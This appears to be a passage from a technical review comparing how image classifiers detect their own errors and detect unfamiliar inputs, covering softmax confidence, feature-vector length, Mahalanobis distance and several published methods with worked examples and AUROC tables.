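p(x | familiar) / p(x | unfamiliar) > (1 − π) / π

where π is the share of familiar images among the inputs, and each p(x | …) measures how common images like x are within that group. The error rule compares classes with one another, while the familiarity rule does not involve classes at all.

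Suppose each image is a single number. Cats follow a bell curve centred on −2 and dogs one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the two are equally common. Unfamiliar images are spread evenly between −10 and 10 and make up half of all inputs, so the familiarity rule accepts ratios above 1. Declining carries a penalty of 0.1, so the error rule requires a probability of at least 90%.

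| Image | Probability of the likelier class | Familiar-to-unfamiliar ratio | Error rule | Familiarity rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.1 | Decline | Accept |
| 2 | 99.97% | 4.0 | Answer | Accept |
| 6 | over 99.99% | 0.001 | Answer | Reject |

An image at 0 is familiar but ambiguous. An image at 6 is unlike almost anything in training, but if it shows a cat or a dog, it is almost certainly a dog. Zhu and colleagues add that some unfamiliar images fall between the classes, where softmax confidence is low. This would explain why softmax confidence does reasonably well on both tasks.

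A well-calibrated network's confidence may still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. A network that gives every answer a confidence of 80% and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not show which answers are wrong. Label smoothing, a training method that softens the target probabilities, can improve calibration by lowering confidence on correct answers as well as wrong ones. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, it reduced the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.901 to 0.814.

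### Rulers and annotations in medical images

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, compared the two tasks on medical images. They trained classifiers on photographs of skin lesions without rulers and on breast ultrasound scans without written annotations. They then tested the classifiers on unmarked images and on 478 images that contained a ruler or an annotation. They measured how well each score separated marked images from unmarked ones, and correct diagnoses from wrong ones. The table gives AUROCs for ResNet-18. The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average was computed from an early layer, where such marks are easier to detect.

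| Task | Softmax confidence | Largest logit | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting rulers | 0.493 | 0.486 | 0.769 |
| Spotting errors, skin lesions | 0.640 | 0.637 | 0.621 |
| Spotting annotations | 0.558 | 0.579 | 0.771 |
| Spotting errors, ultrasound | 0.663 | 0.697 | 0.527 |

Softmax confidence was no better than guessing at spotting rulers, because a ruler did not reliably lower it. To see the effect of each mark, Anthony and Kamnitsas made a copy of the image with the mark covered by pixels from elsewhere in the same picture. Some marks led the network to give high-confidence answers, including some that were wrong only because of the mark.

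The distance was much better at finding marked images but usually worse at finding errors. A VGG-16 network gave the same overall pattern. On the ultrasound scans, the largest logit beat softmax confidence at finding errors, the reverse of what Zhu and colleagues found. The test contained only about 55 scans without annotations and 228 with them, so this result is weak evidence that length helps.

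Another drawback of filtering by softmax confidence was that, among the marked images that passed, a larger share were classified correctly only because of the mark. The filter improved accuracy partly by keeping answers that could become wrong if hospitals used rulers or annotations differently. Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend first rejecting images with a large distance, then rejecting answers with low confidence. In their tests, this combination gave higher accuracy on the remaining images and let through fewer marked images than either filter alone, but it rejected more images.

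### High confidence far from the training data

Anthony and Kamnitsas offer two possible reasons why a mark might raise confidence. The mark may resemble a pattern that went with a diagnosis in the training images. They also cite a 2019 theoretical result by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf that ReLU networks can assign high confidence to inputs far from their training data.

The reasoning starts by multiplying every pixel of an image by a growing number t. Convolutions, ReLUs and pooling are all made of straight-line pieces, so each unit's activation follows a straight line as t grows, until some unit switches on or off. A finite network can have only finitely many such changes along the way. Beyond the last one, every logit follows a single straight line:

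logit of class k = a_k × t + b_k

If class c has the steepest slope, its softmax probability is

1 / (1 + Σ_k exp[−(a_c − a_k) × t − (b_c − b_k)])

where k runs over the other classes. As t grows, every exponential shrinks to zero, so the probability approaches 1. The only exception is a tie for the steepest slope, for instance if all the units have switched off.

A network whose input is a single pixel x shows the effect. Its feature vector is (max(0, x − 2), max(0, 5 − x)). The cat logit is the first feature, and the dog logit is half the second. Suppose all the training images had x between 0 and 4.

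| x | Feature vector | Length | Cat logit | Dog logit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 4) | 4 | 0 | 2 | Dog, 88% |
| 5 | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0 | Cat, 95% |
| 10 | (8, 0) | 8 | 8 | 0 | Cat, 99.97% |
| 20 | (18, 0) | 18 | 18 | 0 | Cat, over 99.99% |

Beyond x = 5 no unit switches on or off, and the network's confidence in "cat" keeps rising whatever the image shows. Logits can grow without limit only if the feature vector does, so a rule that treats longer vectors as more reliable would rate these images the most reliable. The Mahalanobis distance would flag them, because it also grows as the vector moves away from the class averages.

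The result matters less in practice than it may seem to, because pixels have a maximum brightness and nobody can scale a photograph indefinitely. A ruler on a skin lesion also changes only a small part of the picture, so a learned association is a more plausible explanation for the medical cases. The result is compatible with Kang and colleagues' finding that noise and rotation weaken the signal from layer to layer, because those changes do not make the input grow without limit. A scaled-up image may also lose most of its signal in the network, but once the units stop switching, the remaining signal keeps growing with t.

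### Unfamiliar images with long vectors

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, compared ImageNet photographs with photographs from NINCO, a collection of objects outside ImageNet's classes. In a range of ImageNet networks, the NINCO photographs often had longer feature vectors, while artificial images such as noise tended to have short ones. In such networks, a rule that rejects short vectors could catch a plain grey square but accept an unknown animal. Park and colleagues had found shorter vectors for unfamiliar images, but Müller and Hein point out that this work relied mostly on simple networks with very long training.

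Their main subject is the Mahalanobis distance, which turns out to depend heavily on length. Let r be the length of a feature vector and u its direction, so that z = r × u. The squared distance to a class average μ becomes

distance² = r² × uᵀΣ⁻¹u − 2r × uᵀΣ⁻¹μ + μᵀΣ⁻¹μ

where Σ describes how features vary within classes. When r is zero, only the last term remains, and it is the same for every image. Whether the detector accepts a very short vector therefore has almost nothing to do with what the image shows.

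For example, suppose the nearest class average is (4, 0), each feature has a variance of 4 within the class, and the detector divides the squared distance from the average by that variance and rejects results above 7. The vector (0, 6) is at a right angle to the average and scores (16 + 36) / 4 = 13, so the detector rejects it. Halving the vector to (0, 3) leaves its direction unchanged but lowers the score to (16 + 9) / 4 = 6.25, so the detector accepts it.

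Müller and Hein saw the same effect in SwinV2-B, a vision transformer. They rescaled the feature vectors of the NINCO photographs but not those of the ImageNet photographs. The detector classified every NINCO photograph as familiar when the vectors were halved in length, and as unfamiliar when they were doubled. This detector therefore treats short vectors as familiar, whereas a detector based on length alone would treat them as unfamiliar.

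The distance also assumes that every class forms a bell-shaped cloud of the same shape. If that were true, the squared length of a class's vectors would stay close to

‖μ‖² + (sum of the features' variances)

In SwinV2-B, lengths varied far more than this, both within and between classes. As a remedy, Müller and Hein rescale every feature vector to length 1 before computing the averages, variances and distances. In the example, (0, 6) and (0, 3) both become (0, 1) and get the same score.

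With a threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet photographs, rescaling cut the share of NINCO photographs that SwinV2-B's detector wrongly accepted from 58.2% to 31.3%. Across 44 networks and five sets of unfamiliar images, the average fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. The original detector also accepted more than 10% of the images for 10 of 17 kinds of simple artificial image, while the rescaled one did so for none. Rescaling helped 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the exceptions were transformers whose feature lengths already varied little. The third was a ResNet-50, whose rate rose from 49.5% to 52.0%, so rescaling may not help the kind of network this comparison started with.

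Cook and colleagues met the same problem with a different detector. They trained a second network, a normalizing flow, to estimate how common each feature vector is. The flow could estimate that an excellent picture of a cat was rare because its vector was unusually long. After they rescaled the vectors to length 1, the flow's estimates were correlated with both the original length and the classifier's accuracy, although the flow was trained without labels. With ResNet-50, their detector separated textures from ImageNet photographs with an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.805 for softmax confidence. On iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals, it did worse than softmax confidence, with 0.818 against 0.884.

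### Training that gives length a meaning

In an ordinary classifier, any link between length and reliability is a by-product of training, but some methods create one deliberately. MagFace, a face-recognition method from 2021, rewards long vectors, but the longer a vector is, the more closely it must point towards the correct person's direction. A sharp portrait can meet this requirement, while a blurred one gets a lower loss with a shorter vector. Length then indicates how usable the image is rather than whether the answer is correct, since a sharp photograph of someone's identical twin could produce a long vector and still be given the wrong name.

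Regmi, Panthi and colleagues, in *T2FNorm*, use training to separate familiar from unfamiliar images. During training, and whenever the network names a class, the final layer receives a rescaled feature vector:

z / (τ × ‖z‖)

where ‖z‖ is the length of z and τ is 0.1, so every vector has length 10. To decide whether an image is familiar, they skip the division by ‖z‖ and use z / τ. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the original vectors had an average length of 0.9 to 1 for CIFAR-10 images and only 0.15 for images from other datasets.

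The training loss cannot have rewarded long vectors directly, because multiplying z by any positive number leaves the rescaled vector unchanged. Vaze and colleagues' explanation, that the softmax loss lengthens the vectors of easy images, therefore doesn't apply here. Regmi and colleagues attribute the gap to unfamiliar images lacking familiar features, much as Dietterich and Guyer do.

Training that helps a classifier detect unfamiliar images does not necessarily help it detect its own errors. LogitNorm, an older method, rescales the logits during training instead of the features. Regmi and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 it reduced the share of unfamiliar images accepted on softmax confidence from 53.4% to 22.1%, while their own method reduced it to 19.7%. They used a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. But when Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 with LogitNorm,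 the share of errors accepted on softmax confidence rose from 43.3% to 56.3%. The two studies used different networks, but both compared LogitNorm with ordinary training.

### Earlier blocks

If the last block makes unfamiliar images look familiar, an earlier one may be more useful. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that images from other datasets strongly activated the last block of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, but not the block before it. They measure a block's activity by computing

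√(Σ_xy max(0, f_k(x, y))²)

for each channel k, where f_k(x, y) is the value of its feature map at location (x, y), and then averaging over the channels. Because this happens before any pooling, it depends on how the activity is arranged. A 2 × 2 map with 4 in one cell and 0 elsewhere has the same mean as a map filled with 1s, but this measure gives 4 for the first map and 2 for the second.

To choose a block without using any unfamiliar images, Yu and colleagues cut each training image into nine pieces and shuffle them. For every block, they compute the ratio of the original image's activity to the shuffled copy's, then pick the block with the highest average ratio. They reason that a block that responds to whole objects should respond less to their shuffled parts.

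With thresholds set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, a test based on the chosen block's activity in ResNet-18 accepted 7.1% of photographs of house numbers, while one based on softmax confidence accepted 52.1%. The first test had no advantage on photographs of scenes, where it accepted 62.5% and the softmax test accepted 60.7%. Yu and colleagues relate this to visual complexity. Early blocks respond to edges, so a busy image can activate them strongly even if it contains no familiar object, while a simple image such as a house number activates them little.

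Yu and colleagues also kept the direction of the final feature vector but replaced its length with the activity of the chosen block. For ResNet-18, this raised the average AUROC of softmax confidence on unfamiliar images from 0.919 to 0.947. Taking the length from a better block can therefore improve softmax confidence, at least for detecting unfamiliar images. The best block depends on the network. Among ImageNet networks, the procedure chose the second-to-last block in ResNet-50 but the last one in VGG-16 and MobileNetV3. Yu and colleagues did not test any of these scores on the network's own errors.

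### Several layers together

Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, did include errors in their tests. Their method, MACS, checks whether the layers lead up to the answer in the usual way:

1. Compress the activations entering each chosen layer into a short list of numbers.
2. Compare that list with clusters found among the training images. Each cluster has a known mix of classes, so this gives an estimate of the class probabilities at that layer.
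3. Put the estimates from all the layers side by side to form a map.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between this map and the typical map for the predicted class. The typical map comes from training images that the network classified correctly and confidently.

Suppose that for a typical cat, three successive layers give "cat" a probability of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and "dog" the remainder. For one photograph, the layers give "cat" 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and the score is 0.99. For another, they give "cat" 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and the score is 0.80. The last layer gives "cat" the same probability in both cases, but the first two layers give "dog" the higher probability for the second photograph.

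Capelli and colleagues tested MACS on VGG-16 and on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, both fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The table gives AUROCs. PGD is an adversarial attack that makes the network give wrong answers with high confidence.

| What the score has to detect | VGG-16, softmax confidence | VGG-16, MACS | ViT-B/16, softmax confidence | ViT-B/16, MACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own errors | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
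| Photographs of scenes | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| House numbers | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| PGD attacks | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.87 |

The earlier layers help most against attacks, which are designed to make the final confidence misleading. For ordinary errors, softmax confidence is still better overall, although MACS does slightly better when each score is set to accept 95% of VGG-16's correct answers. At that setting, MACS accepts 63% of the errors and softmax confidence accepts 65%. A version of the Mahalanobis distance computed from VGG-16's penultimate layer scored 0.46 on errors, slightly worse than guessing. If a network confuses two similar classes, the feature vector may lie close to the average of the wrong class, in which case the distance doesn't reveal the mistake.
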